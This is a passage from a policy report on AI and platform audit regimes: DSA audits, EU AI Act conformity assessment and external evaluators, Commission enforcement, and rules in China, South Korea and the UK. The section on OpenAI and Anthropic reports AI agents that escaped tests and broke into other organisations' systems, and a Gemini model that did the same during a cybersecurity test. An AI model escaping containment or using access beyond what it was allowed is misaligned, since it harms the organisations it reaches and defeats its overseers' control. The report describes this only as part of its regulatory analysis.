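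Solarova and colleagues see a pattern in which auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence gave negative conclusions, while positive conclusions rested on unsupported claims. Four reports are a small sample, the researchers had only the public versions, and TikTok may have kept worse records. But KPMG's negative conclusion is also odd under the regulation's definitions. "Negative" should mean that the auditor is reasonably sure the platform broke the duty, and a lack of evidence doesn't establish that.

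A single audit firm could also apply different criteria to different clients. The act bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. In auditing Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, EY accepted a user's stated age as the test for this. For YouTube, EY wrote that it had validated how the platform sorts minors from adults using several sources of data, but gave no accuracy figures.

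Holznagel found that EY's Facebook audit generally took its criteria from the text of the act and from "management's definition" of its terms. Meta defined a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours. It defined "frequently" posting illegal content as seven infringements in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel objects that this approach measures compliance with Meta's reading of the law, whereas Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the law itself. The delegated regulation contributes to the problem by requiring auditors to base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks, though Holznagel thinks that requirement should cover only metrics. One benefit is that outsiders now know Meta's benchmarks.

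Auditors were most cautious about the vaguest duties. For example, a platform must assess risks before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. Albert notes that the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. They did not propose a threshold for "critical". Most auditors checked that a risk assessment process existed and that the paperwork was in order. In the second round of audits, only 30% of services got a positive conclusion without comments on the duty to reduce systemic risks. Another 43% got a positive conclusion with comments, 9% got a negative one, and for 17% the auditor reached no conclusion.

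The Commission can narrow this discretion by issuing guidance. It published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their measures with those guidelines.

Auditors' methods also varied. Some mainly tested the platform's internal controls, while others checked the results directly. KPMG found no consistent approach to the general duty to protect minors. In Zalando's audit, the auditor never found the controls good enough to rely on. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research that found large differences in how auditors drew samples and how openly they described them.

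The accounting firms were most reluctant to give assurance on the platforms' algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and Holznagel found similar statements from KPMG and Deloitte. The first-round auditors worked under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information. Its techniques, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and repeating a control to see if it works, are better suited to a ledger than to a recommender system that keeps retraining on new data.

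Solarova and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations would have missed this error, but running test accounts would have exposed it. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to simulate users in this way, though they concede that overly rigid rules would not fit every platform.

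In the second round of audits, KPMG counted no negative conclusions on platforms' duties for recommender systems, down from between 13% and 25% in the first. These duties concern disclosure and user choice, so a platform can meet them even if its feed is harmful. In November 2026, the EU told TikTok to change its recommendation feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

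### When the Commission is already investigating

The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advised that auditors should often give no conclusion on a duty the Commission is already investigating. In the first round, EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook for this reason and KPMG skipped six for TikTok, which leaves the public without an audit conclusion on the duties most in doubt. EY argued that the Commission might have evidence that EY hadn't seen. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that justifies these omissions, and Albert suspects that the firms fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

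FTI did not follow this advice. The Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over systemic risks. FTI still examined how X handled those risks and reached negative conclusions in 2024. For example, X had a policy of leaving more borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI complained that X had treated this only as a way to reduce risk, when it thought the policy might also create some.

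X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the open investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties. Its investigation of systemic risks was still open when Albert wrote later that month, so the Commission had neither confirmed nor contradicted FTI's main findings.

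Meta's case went further, though no audit conclusion contributed to it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), a press release of 3 December, states the provisional view that Meta did not adequately assess or reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It adds that the risk stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four yearly assessments. EY had given no conclusion on the duties to assess and reduce risk in Facebook's first audit. The Commission opened its case in April 2024, months before that audit came out, so the audit can't have prompted it.

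### Who chooses and who pays

X's change of auditor is the best evidence critics have that platforms can seek out a lenient auditor. Solarova and colleagues warn of "audit capture", in which auditors depend on the platforms they judge. They list rotating audit firms, state-funded auditors and adversarial audits as neglected alternatives. Experiments in other industries have involved changing who pays the auditor.

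Some rules and evidence ease the concern about auditors' independence. The delegated regulation forbids platforms from influencing their auditors' methods or conclusions, and requires the audit report to include the contract between them as an annex. Most platforms got a negative overall opinion in the first round, yet 17 of 19 kept their auditor. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row, so a harsh auditor can keep its client. Albert acknowledges that some EU audit regimes require companies to change auditors periodically, so changing auditors is not suspicious by itself. The act also relies on other transparency tools, which Zornetta (2026) examines alongside the audits.

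The low rate of dismissals is weaker evidence of auditors' independence than it seems. A negative overall opinion is unlikely to lose an auditor a client when nearly every platform gets one, but a negative conclusion on systemic risk could. In the first round only FTI gave such a conclusion, and it lost its client, X. This is a single case, and X has not said that the findings were the reason. Pornhub kept its auditor but again refused to introduce age verification across its site, so the auditor's independence did not make the audit effective there.

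### ChatGPT comes under the act

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it was the first chatbot to come under this part of the act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The first audit period starts then, and the auditor has up to a year from that date to finish the report, so the public may not see an audit of ChatGPT before 2028.

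The scope of that audit is uncertain. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU but accounts for only part of ChatGPT's use. Search is now fully integrated into the product, so an auditor will have to decide what counts as search. The AI Act, a separate EU law, covers the underlying model.

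AI features on platforms the Commission has already designated fall within those platforms' audits. Under the delegated regulation, which mentions chat functions built on large language models, auditors must examine the platform's controls first and choose their tests based on what they find. In its 2026 risk assessment, Google added the risks that people use AI to think about suicide and form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X is under investigation over non-consensual sexual images from its own chatbot, Grok, but its risk assessment treated such images mostly as made elsewhere. If X's auditor again withholds conclusions on duties under investigation, the audit may not test that part of the assessment.

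## Conformity checks and outside evaluation under the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and legislators adopted it in 2024. The Act relies mainly on conformity assessment, a method the EU already used for lifts, toys and medical devices, rather than the yearly outside audits that the Digital Services Act requires of large platforms. For most "high-risk" AI systems, the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) carries out this assessment itself. During the negotiations, legislators added rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots. These models do not go through conformity assessment, and whether an outsider examines them depends largely on a voluntary code.

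### Two routes to the market

An AI system can be high-risk under the act because of its use or the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. AI that is a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I is high-risk if the product needs a third-party assessment. The requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, training data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

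Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider makes three checks. It verifies that its quality management system (its written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping) complies with the act. It compares the system's technical documentation with the requirements. It also confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the documentation later, but no outsider has to read it before the sale.

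Under Annex VII, a notified body chosen and paid by the provider examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. Where relevant, it also gets full access to the training and test data. If the notified body isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. It can examine the trained model, including the parameters, only after exhausting other reasonable means of verification and giving reasons for the request. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, valid for up to four years for Annex III systems, and periodically audits the quality management system. If it refuses the certificate, the provider can't lawfully sell the system.

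The act makes it harder to seek out a lenient assessor than the DSA does. A provider must declare that it hasn't filed the same application with another notified body, and notified bodies must tell each other which quality management systems they have refused to approve. Under the DSA, X could replace the auditor that had criticised it.

### Which systems need a notified body

Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside assessment by a notified body. These systems include remote face recognition, emotion recognition and software that sorts people by sensitive traits. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may choose internal control instead. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority acts as the notified body.

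Within Annex III of the AI Act, the work of notified bodies "currently concerns only biometric AI systems", according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that amended the Act. Verma and colleagues overstate this role when they write that notified bodies also evaluate AI for hiring, education, critical infrastructure and government services.

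A product that contains AI is still assessed under its own product law. A medical device that needs a notified body under the medical device rules still needs one, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. A manufacturer that adds AI keeps this option only if it also applies standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements.

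In 2021 the Commission favoured self-assessment mainly because expertise was scarce. Product certifiers knew about machines and electrical safety but had little experience of problems such as discrimination by a credit-scoring model. The act lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure to other Annex III uses later, taking into account whether there are enough qualified assessors. Self-assessment was a reasonable starting point, but it may prolong the shortage, because firms have little reason to train assessors for work that no law requires.

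Under the AI Act, the vendor of a tool that ranks résumés assesses its own work, whereas New York requires an independent bias audit. The vendor must check its data for bias, document the tool's design and provide for human oversight. These requirements cover much more than an impact ratio, but the act does not set a minimum ratio or require the vendor to publish one. The act places the duty on the vendor, which usually holds the data that New York's auditors struggled to get.

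Companies also make the first judgment about whether the rules cover them. A provider may conclude that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. It must record its reasons before sale and register the system. The Digital Omnibus shortened the registration entry but kept both duties, so authorities can look up which companies claimed the exemption and ask for their reasons. New York's enforcers had no such list, and neither regime identifies companies that ignore the law altogether.

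The public sees little of the assessment. The database entry includes the declaration of conformity and details of any certificate, but not the technical documentation or a notified body's report. Entries for policing and migration systems are in a section closed to the public.

### Standards that arrived late

The act's requirements are broad. A high-risk system must, for instance, have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn such phrases into steps that an engineer can follow and an assessor can check. A provider that applies a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. An ISO standard that the EU has not cited gives no such presumption.

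In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards on ten subjects by the end of April 2025. Nine concern the provider's responsibilities, such as data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The tenth is conformity assessment, including the competence of the people who carry it out.

CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. The first draft standard to reach public comment, on quality management, did so only in October 2025. The European Union gave the delay as a main reason for the Digital Omnibus, along with the slow creation of national authorities and assessment frameworks. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* argues that the act calls for audits but gives little guidance on where in a system they should take place, who should take part or which qualities they should evaluate.

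Late standards have a perverse effect on biometrics, because they make outside assessment compulsory while the procedure is least settled. Until harmonised standards or substitute specifications exist, every provider of a high-risk biometric system must go to a notified body, which has to work without the standards that would guide it. Once the standards exist, providers that apply them in full can assess themselves, even though notified bodies would then have precise requirements to check.

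### The dates now in force

The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for Annex I products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes.

| Type of AI | Who assesses it before sale | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
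| Biometrics, with harmonised standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Other high-risk biometrics | A notified body or public authority | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the product law requires | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | No conformity assessment | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

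The Commission first proposed starting the high-risk rules once it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than the dates in the table. The final text instead fixes those dates as the start. This gives providers certainty, but if the standards are delayed again, they will have to assess themselves against the broad wording of the act.

The postponement also lets more systems avoid conformity assessment. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it may keep selling the same type and model without extra certification until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without being assessed. AI changes quickly enough to limit this, but providers would have a reason to describe their updates as minor.

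Legislators tried to speed up the supply of assessors. A notified body already approved under a product law may assess AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026 if it meets certain conditions. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Act's rules for AI in these products begin only in August 2028, about six months after the temporary permission ends, so the permission helps mainly with early assessments. The bodies will need their new designations promptly to be ready when the rules begin. Each designation will specify the kinds of AI that the body is competent to assess.

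The Digital Omnibus exempts machinery from most of the AI Act and requires the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, also supervises some AI systems, mainly those built on the provider's own general-purpose model. The Commission is responsible for any third-party assessment of these systems before sale.

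The amendments also make the DSA risk assessment and yearly audit the "first point of entry" for examining an AI system that is, or is part of, a very large platform or search engine. An audit of ChatGPT's search function could serve this purpose. However, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

### What general-purpose models owe

The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Article 53 of the final act requires providers to document these models, inform companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission, open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless they are models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into that category.

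Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which tries to make the model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The article doesn't require anyone outside the company to take part. The act's list of documents for these models refers to "internal and/or external" adversarial testing, so a company that tests only in-house can comply.

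The question of outside assessment moved to the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted to show providers how to meet these duties. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), written while the drafters were finishing the code, argues that outside assessment should be compulsory because whoever tests a general-purpose model has wide freedom over the method. A company testing itself therefore designs the test and grades its own results. The paper also argues that outside assessment would help small firms. A carmaker can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up has to accept a large AI company's model on the terms offered, and an independent assessment would give it information it can't negotiate for.

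Soder and Oueslati add that EU law requires outside assessment even for syringes and boilers. This comparison is weaker than the others, because assessors of AI models, unlike those of boilers, have no established tests and cannot agree on when a model is dangerous. The AI Act also doesn't require outside assessment for most high-risk systems. Soder and Oueslati reply that a mandate would create the missing assessors, because new firms will enter the market only if they can count on the work. They proposed exempting companies that find no qualified assessor in a four-week search, and wanted the AI Office to accredit assessors.

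### The Code's terms on outside evaluators

The final Code came out on 10 July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed its safety and security chapter, but Meta refused to sign the Code. Signatories promise to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves, unless one of two exemptions applies.

One exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model with an acceptable level of the same risk. The company makes the comparison, and among other conditions, the new model must not score higher than the earlier one on simple tests of the relevant capabilities. A more capable flagship model should rarely qualify, but a smaller or lightly revised one might.

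The other exemption covers a company that searched early but failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call lasting 20 business days, the same four weeks that Soder and Oueslati had suggested. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. An evaluator must have expertise in the risk, be skilled in testing models and handle information securely. Until the AI Office provides more detail, companies have considerable freedom to decide who qualifies.

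Signatories also promise that, after release, they will give suitable outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exemption applies. They agree not to retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish their findings. ProPublica and other private researchers never had a comparable promise.

The AI Office sees more of the results than the public does. Each signatory of the Code sends it a model report, which includes any available reports from external evaluators, subject to confidentiality. A company that used no external evaluator has to explain in the report which exemption applies. The company publishes a summary if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken its safeguards. The Code does not require the company to publish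 the external evaluators' full reports.

### Whether this is an audit duty

Neither the act nor the Code requires developers of general-purpose models to undergo an audit. The act requires them to evaluate their models but lets them do it alone. The Code adds testing by outsiders, but only for companies that sign it. The outsiders do not have to conclude whether the company complied with the act, followed its own safety framework or reported its results honestly. A signatory may rely on its internal audit function or an equivalent for assurance on how it manages risk, with outside assurance "as appropriate". Soder and Oueslati had wanted outsiders to review the company's risk management as well as its model.

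The Code's legal force is also limited. According to the Digital Omnibus, codes of practice, unlike harmonised standards, "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Providers may still demonstrate compliance by relying on a code that the Commission judges adequate, and those that don't sign must show compliance by other adequate means. This gives signatories a good reason to use external evaluators, since dropping them would invite questions from the AI Office. But a company could obtain outside evaluation without commissioning an audit.

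Testing the model alone may also miss problems in the products built on it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* cites research in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI assessed a model and only 3% assessed a full system. A model that passes its tests may still cause harm once another company connects it to customer records and payment tools.

### Scoring the evaluators

On 15 July 2026 the AI Office presented a proposal for judging whether evaluators of general-purpose AI models are qualified and independent enough. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report on the online workshop, describes a system for scoring both. Evaluators need knowledge of the risk and practical skill in testing for it, and they must be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

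Experts from 19 organisations attended. They gave the proposal positive feedback, but also raised concerns and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office had picked organisations with experience of evaluating general-purpose models, so some of them could later be scored themselves. These organisations know the work best, but they also have an interest in which criteria the AI Office sets.

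The AI Office published the report on 21 October and described its views as subject to change. It presented external evaluators as a key part of assessing risk under Article 55(1)(b). That provision requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the Code adds the use of external evaluators. A score could help the AI Office decide how much weight to give an evaluation, but it would not settle how long to test a model, which attacks to try or what result is alarming.

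### The Commission's own evaluations and fines

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and interview a provider. It can also evaluate a model itself, either to judge compliance when the documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. It can then require the provider to fix problems or to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access or supplying misleading information. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported that the AI Office would probably begin with safety and security.

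The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission gets access to a provider's AI model to test it. The Commission first decides what access it needs and by when. It may ask for source code, model weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and alter the model's internal state while it runs. Access may include everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider can't see which tests officials run.

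The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. These ties do not automatically disqualify an expert. A ban could exclude many of the people who know how to test advanced models, since AI companies are their main clients. Providers can object to an expert, and the Commission can dismiss one whose independence comes into serious doubt.

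Before fining a provider, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply and can see the evidence, though only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the confidential parts. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, if it finds at first sight that the provider has broken the act and there is a risk of serious damage. The regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), sets a five-year limit for imposing fines. If the conduct was continuous or repeated, the five years run from the day it ended.

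These powers resemble a regulatory inspection more than an audit, and no model has to be evaluated at set intervals. The regulation's rules on evaluations do not prescribe test methods or a level of assurance, and do not require the Commission to publish its findings.

Staffing limits how often the Commission can use them. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), and Stan (2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit that size can examine a few models closely but could hardly repeat every provider's tests. It will therefore depend on the quality of the evidence that companies and their evaluators submit, so the lack of an auditing standard is a problem for the Commission too.

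### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

The first case concerns AI agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 and broke into other organisations' systems. On 31 July, two days before the new powers began, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies. The companies supplied documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

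Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, announced in October that the AI Office had sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Virkkunen did not name the companies but said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The answers should help the AI Office understand how the companies apply the Code's terms on outsiders. According to the European Commission, the act's scientific panel, a group of experts that advises the AI Office, also held a special meeting on loss of control of models on 9 October.

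On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. Its sources said the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the report and a Commission spokesperson's response, which confirmed only that officials had requested information and were assessing the replies. As of 6 December the Commission had not announced formal proceedings, although several headlines had described the companies as under investigation since October.

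Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers the incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and both breaches happened during tests. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that breaks into a real company is acting outside a laboratory, but an accidental escape doesn't easily fit the definition of a trial for an intended purpose.

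People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could also amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is stronger if the provider already sells the model involved or later releases it. Article 55 requires the provider of a model on the market to assess the model's risks, and according to the act's preamble this should continue throughout the model's life. An escape during testing would then be evidence of how well the provider had met that duty. The argument is much harder to make for a model that is only ever used inside the company.

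Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google also disclosed a similar incident in September, when a Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. If the exemption covers such tests, the Commission could demand the weights of a model on sale but might have no power over a more dangerous one that a company keeps for its own research.

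## Audit rules in China, South Korea and the United Kingdom, 2022 to 2026

China, South Korea and the United Kingdom differ in who checks AI systems. In China, companies usually examine themselves and the state reviews the results, though regulators can order an outside audit after a privacy failure. South Korea requires companies to manage and document their own risks, and encourages them to seek outside certification. The UK has no general duty to audit AI and is trying to build a profession of auditors that companies will hire by choice.

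### China: filing and security assessment

China has separate rules for different uses of AI. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) lists the main ones, which cover recommendation algorithms (in force since March 2022), deepfakes (January 2023), generative AI (August 2023) and the labelling of AI-made content (September 2025). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued each of them jointly with other agencies.

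The 2022 rules introduced algorithm filing, under which a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must register the algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of launch. The company describes the algorithm's type and purpose and attaches its own assessment of the risks. The CAC publishes a list of filed algorithms with a short description of each, but not the companies' assessments.

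Under the 2023 rules, generative AI services of the same kind need both a filing and a security assessment, which in practice comes before a chatbot opens to the public. The company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm, and officials then review it. The criteria include political content, discrimination, privacy and whether the training data is legal. This review is more like licensing than an audit, because officials decide whether the service may open and don't publish a reasoned conclusion. People in China can find out that a company has filed its chatbot, but not how the chatbot performed in the assessment.

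### China's personal information audits

China's most detailed rules on auditing come from privacy law. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Administrative Measures for Personal Information Protection Compliance Audits* (2025) took effect on 1 May 2025. They require organisations that handle personal information to audit their compliance regularly, and at least once every two years if they hold information on more than 10 million people. State bodies are exempt. An organisation may use its own staff for the audit or hire a "specialized agency".

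Regulators can require an audit by an outside agency when a company's handling of data poses serious risks or may harm many people's rights, or after a leak that affects more than a million people, or more than 100,000 if the information is sensitive, such as medical records. The company pays the agency and must give it the support it needs. The agency's report goes to the regulator. The company must then fix the problems as the regulator directs and report on the fixes within 15 working days of completing them.

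An annex lists what auditors must examine, including automated decisions. If a shopping app with 20 million users sets prices by algorithm, its auditor must check whether the results are fair, whether the company assessed the impact beforehand, whether users can easily refuse decisions that seriously affect them, and whether the algorithm gives some customers unreasonably worse terms because of their habits. The annex doesn't define "fair" or "unreasonable", and it sets no sample size or level of assurance.

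An agency and its affiliates may audit the same organisation no more than three times in a row, a tighter limit than the EU's Digital Services Act sets. The largest platforms must also set up a body, made up mainly of outsiders, to oversee the audits. But these safeguards do little for the ordinary audits that a smaller company's own staff carry out every two years.

The measures don't require anyone to publish an audit report, and the agency must keep business secrets confidential. But auditors of the largest platforms check the "social responsibility report" on privacy that these companies issue. The audits don't cover AI risks unrelated to personal information, such as a model helping someone make a weapon.

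### South Korea: documented self-checks

South Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Legislators modelled it on the EU's AI Act but made it less strict. It applies to "high-impact" AI, which it defines as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas (CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). These areas include energy, drinking water, medical devices, biometrics in criminal investigations, hiring, lending, transport and the assessment of schoolchildren.

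The company decides whether its system is high-impact and may ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm. If it is, the company has five duties, none of which requires an outside opinion. It must plan how to manage risks, explain the system's results as far as technically feasible, protect users, assign people to oversee the system, and keep documents that prove it did all this.

The ministry then used guidelines and a decree to narrow the act considerably. Park reports that the guidelines count hiring software as high-impact only if hiring is fully automated. New York's law, by contrast, also covers some tools that leave the final decision to a recruiter. The ministry acknowledged that few systems other than highly automated self-driving cars currently qualify as high-impact. Even those cars are exempt from some or all of the duties if they comply with their own sector's laws.

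The guidelines also changed whom the act protects. Suppose a developer builds hiring software and an employer uses it to reject an applicant. Under the EU's act, both companies have duties meant to protect the applicant. In the Korean ministry's reading, the employer is the "user" whom the developer must protect, and the applicant, who is not a user, is owed none of these duties. Park objects that AI "does not read contracts to decide whom to affect". Park helped draft a proposal to reform the act and so is not a neutral critic, but the presidential council on AI strategy has also called for amendments. An auditor following the current guidelines could conclude, without checking how the software treats applicants, that the developer had met every requirement.

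### Korean certification and the largest models

South Korea encourages outside verification but doesn't require it. Article 30 of the act is titled "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness" (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, explains that providers of high-impact AI should "endeavour" to get certified in advance, and that users should favour certified systems but may use others. Companies must also "endeavour" to assess the effect of high-impact AI on basic rights, though Park notes that they face no order or fine if they don't. The main incentive is public procurement, since state agencies must give priority to products that have had such an assessment.

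In October 2025 the Business Software Alliance, an American trade group, asked the South Korean government not to make outside certification compulsory. According to Park, the government considered the group's views carefully because of South Korea's alliance with the United States, possible trade disputes and its need for American technology.

The act places separate duties on companies with very large systems. They must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the ministry. These duties apply if training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations, the system uses state-of-the-art technology, and its risks could broadly affect life, safety or basic rights. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. When Park wrote in early 2026, no Korean model reached the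 Korean threshold, and only a few American ones appeared to. The ministry therefore depends on foreign companies' accounts of their own models, and the act doesn't require those companies to publish what they submit.

### A year without fines

Violating the Korean act can lead to an order to correct or suspend a service, or a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000). A New York employer could in theory owe that much after using an unaudited hiring tool for two weeks. A suspension order would matter far more to a large AI company than a fine of this size.

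The ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for a grace period of at least a year, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, an American government guide for exporters. The ministry makes exceptions for serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The law firm Shin & Kim says the grace period also covers corrective orders. During this period, the ministry runs a help desk that answers companies' questions about their duties.

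The privacy association IAPP quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium", which is fair for most companies. The pause gives them time to learn the rules, since new guidelines were issued only on the day the rules took effect. It also means officials will seldom look at companies' self-checks, so the first year will produce little evidence of whether those checks are any good.

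### The United Kingdom: a profession before a mandate

The UK leaves AI mostly to the regulators of individual sectors, such as finance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published in September, sets out a plan to expand the market for outside checks on AI. "Assurance" covers audits and other ways of measuring and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. The department counted 524 companies selling such services in the UK and valued the market at £1.01 billion in 2024. It thought the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell.

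The roadmap describes problems with the quality of what these companies sell. None of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. The department also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Auditors mostly learn on the job, and clients often withhold information because they worry about trade secrets or don't know what an auditor needs.

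The department weighed three remedies:

- **Certifying or registering professionals.** An individual would have to show the right skills, as in law or dentistry. This could reassure clients and give newcomers a recognised route into the work, but it needs training courses and agreement on what the profession covers.
- **Certifying processes.** A firm would earn a quality mark for a method, such as its way of doing a bias audit. This would make audits more consistent. It is also slow and expensive: a comparable cybersecurity scheme took an average of six months to a year per certificate, and many firms opted out because of the cost.
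- **Accrediting firms.** UKAS would confirm that an organisation is competent and impartial. But assurance firms offer such varied services that common requirements would be hard to write, and few suitable standards exist.

The department chose to start with professionals. It decided against starting with processes partly because certifying them could imply a consensus on method that doesn't exist, and would make it harder for firms to change their methods as practice improves. The argument is sound, but it also applies to certifying professionals, because an examiner has to decide what a competent auditor would do, and the department admits that nobody yet knows what mix of skills the job requires. It thought setting up a regulator for the profession immediately would be premature for much the same reason.

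A register would still avoid a weakness of New York's law, which lets almost anyone without a conflict of interest be an auditor. But it would not give auditors access to clients' models. The roadmap proposes guidelines on sharing information and secure systems in which auditors can examine a model without copying it, but creates no right of access. Soder and Oueslati argued in the EU debate that assessors will appear only if the law guarantees them work. Britain is relying instead on customers' demand for trustworthy AI.

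### Later British steps

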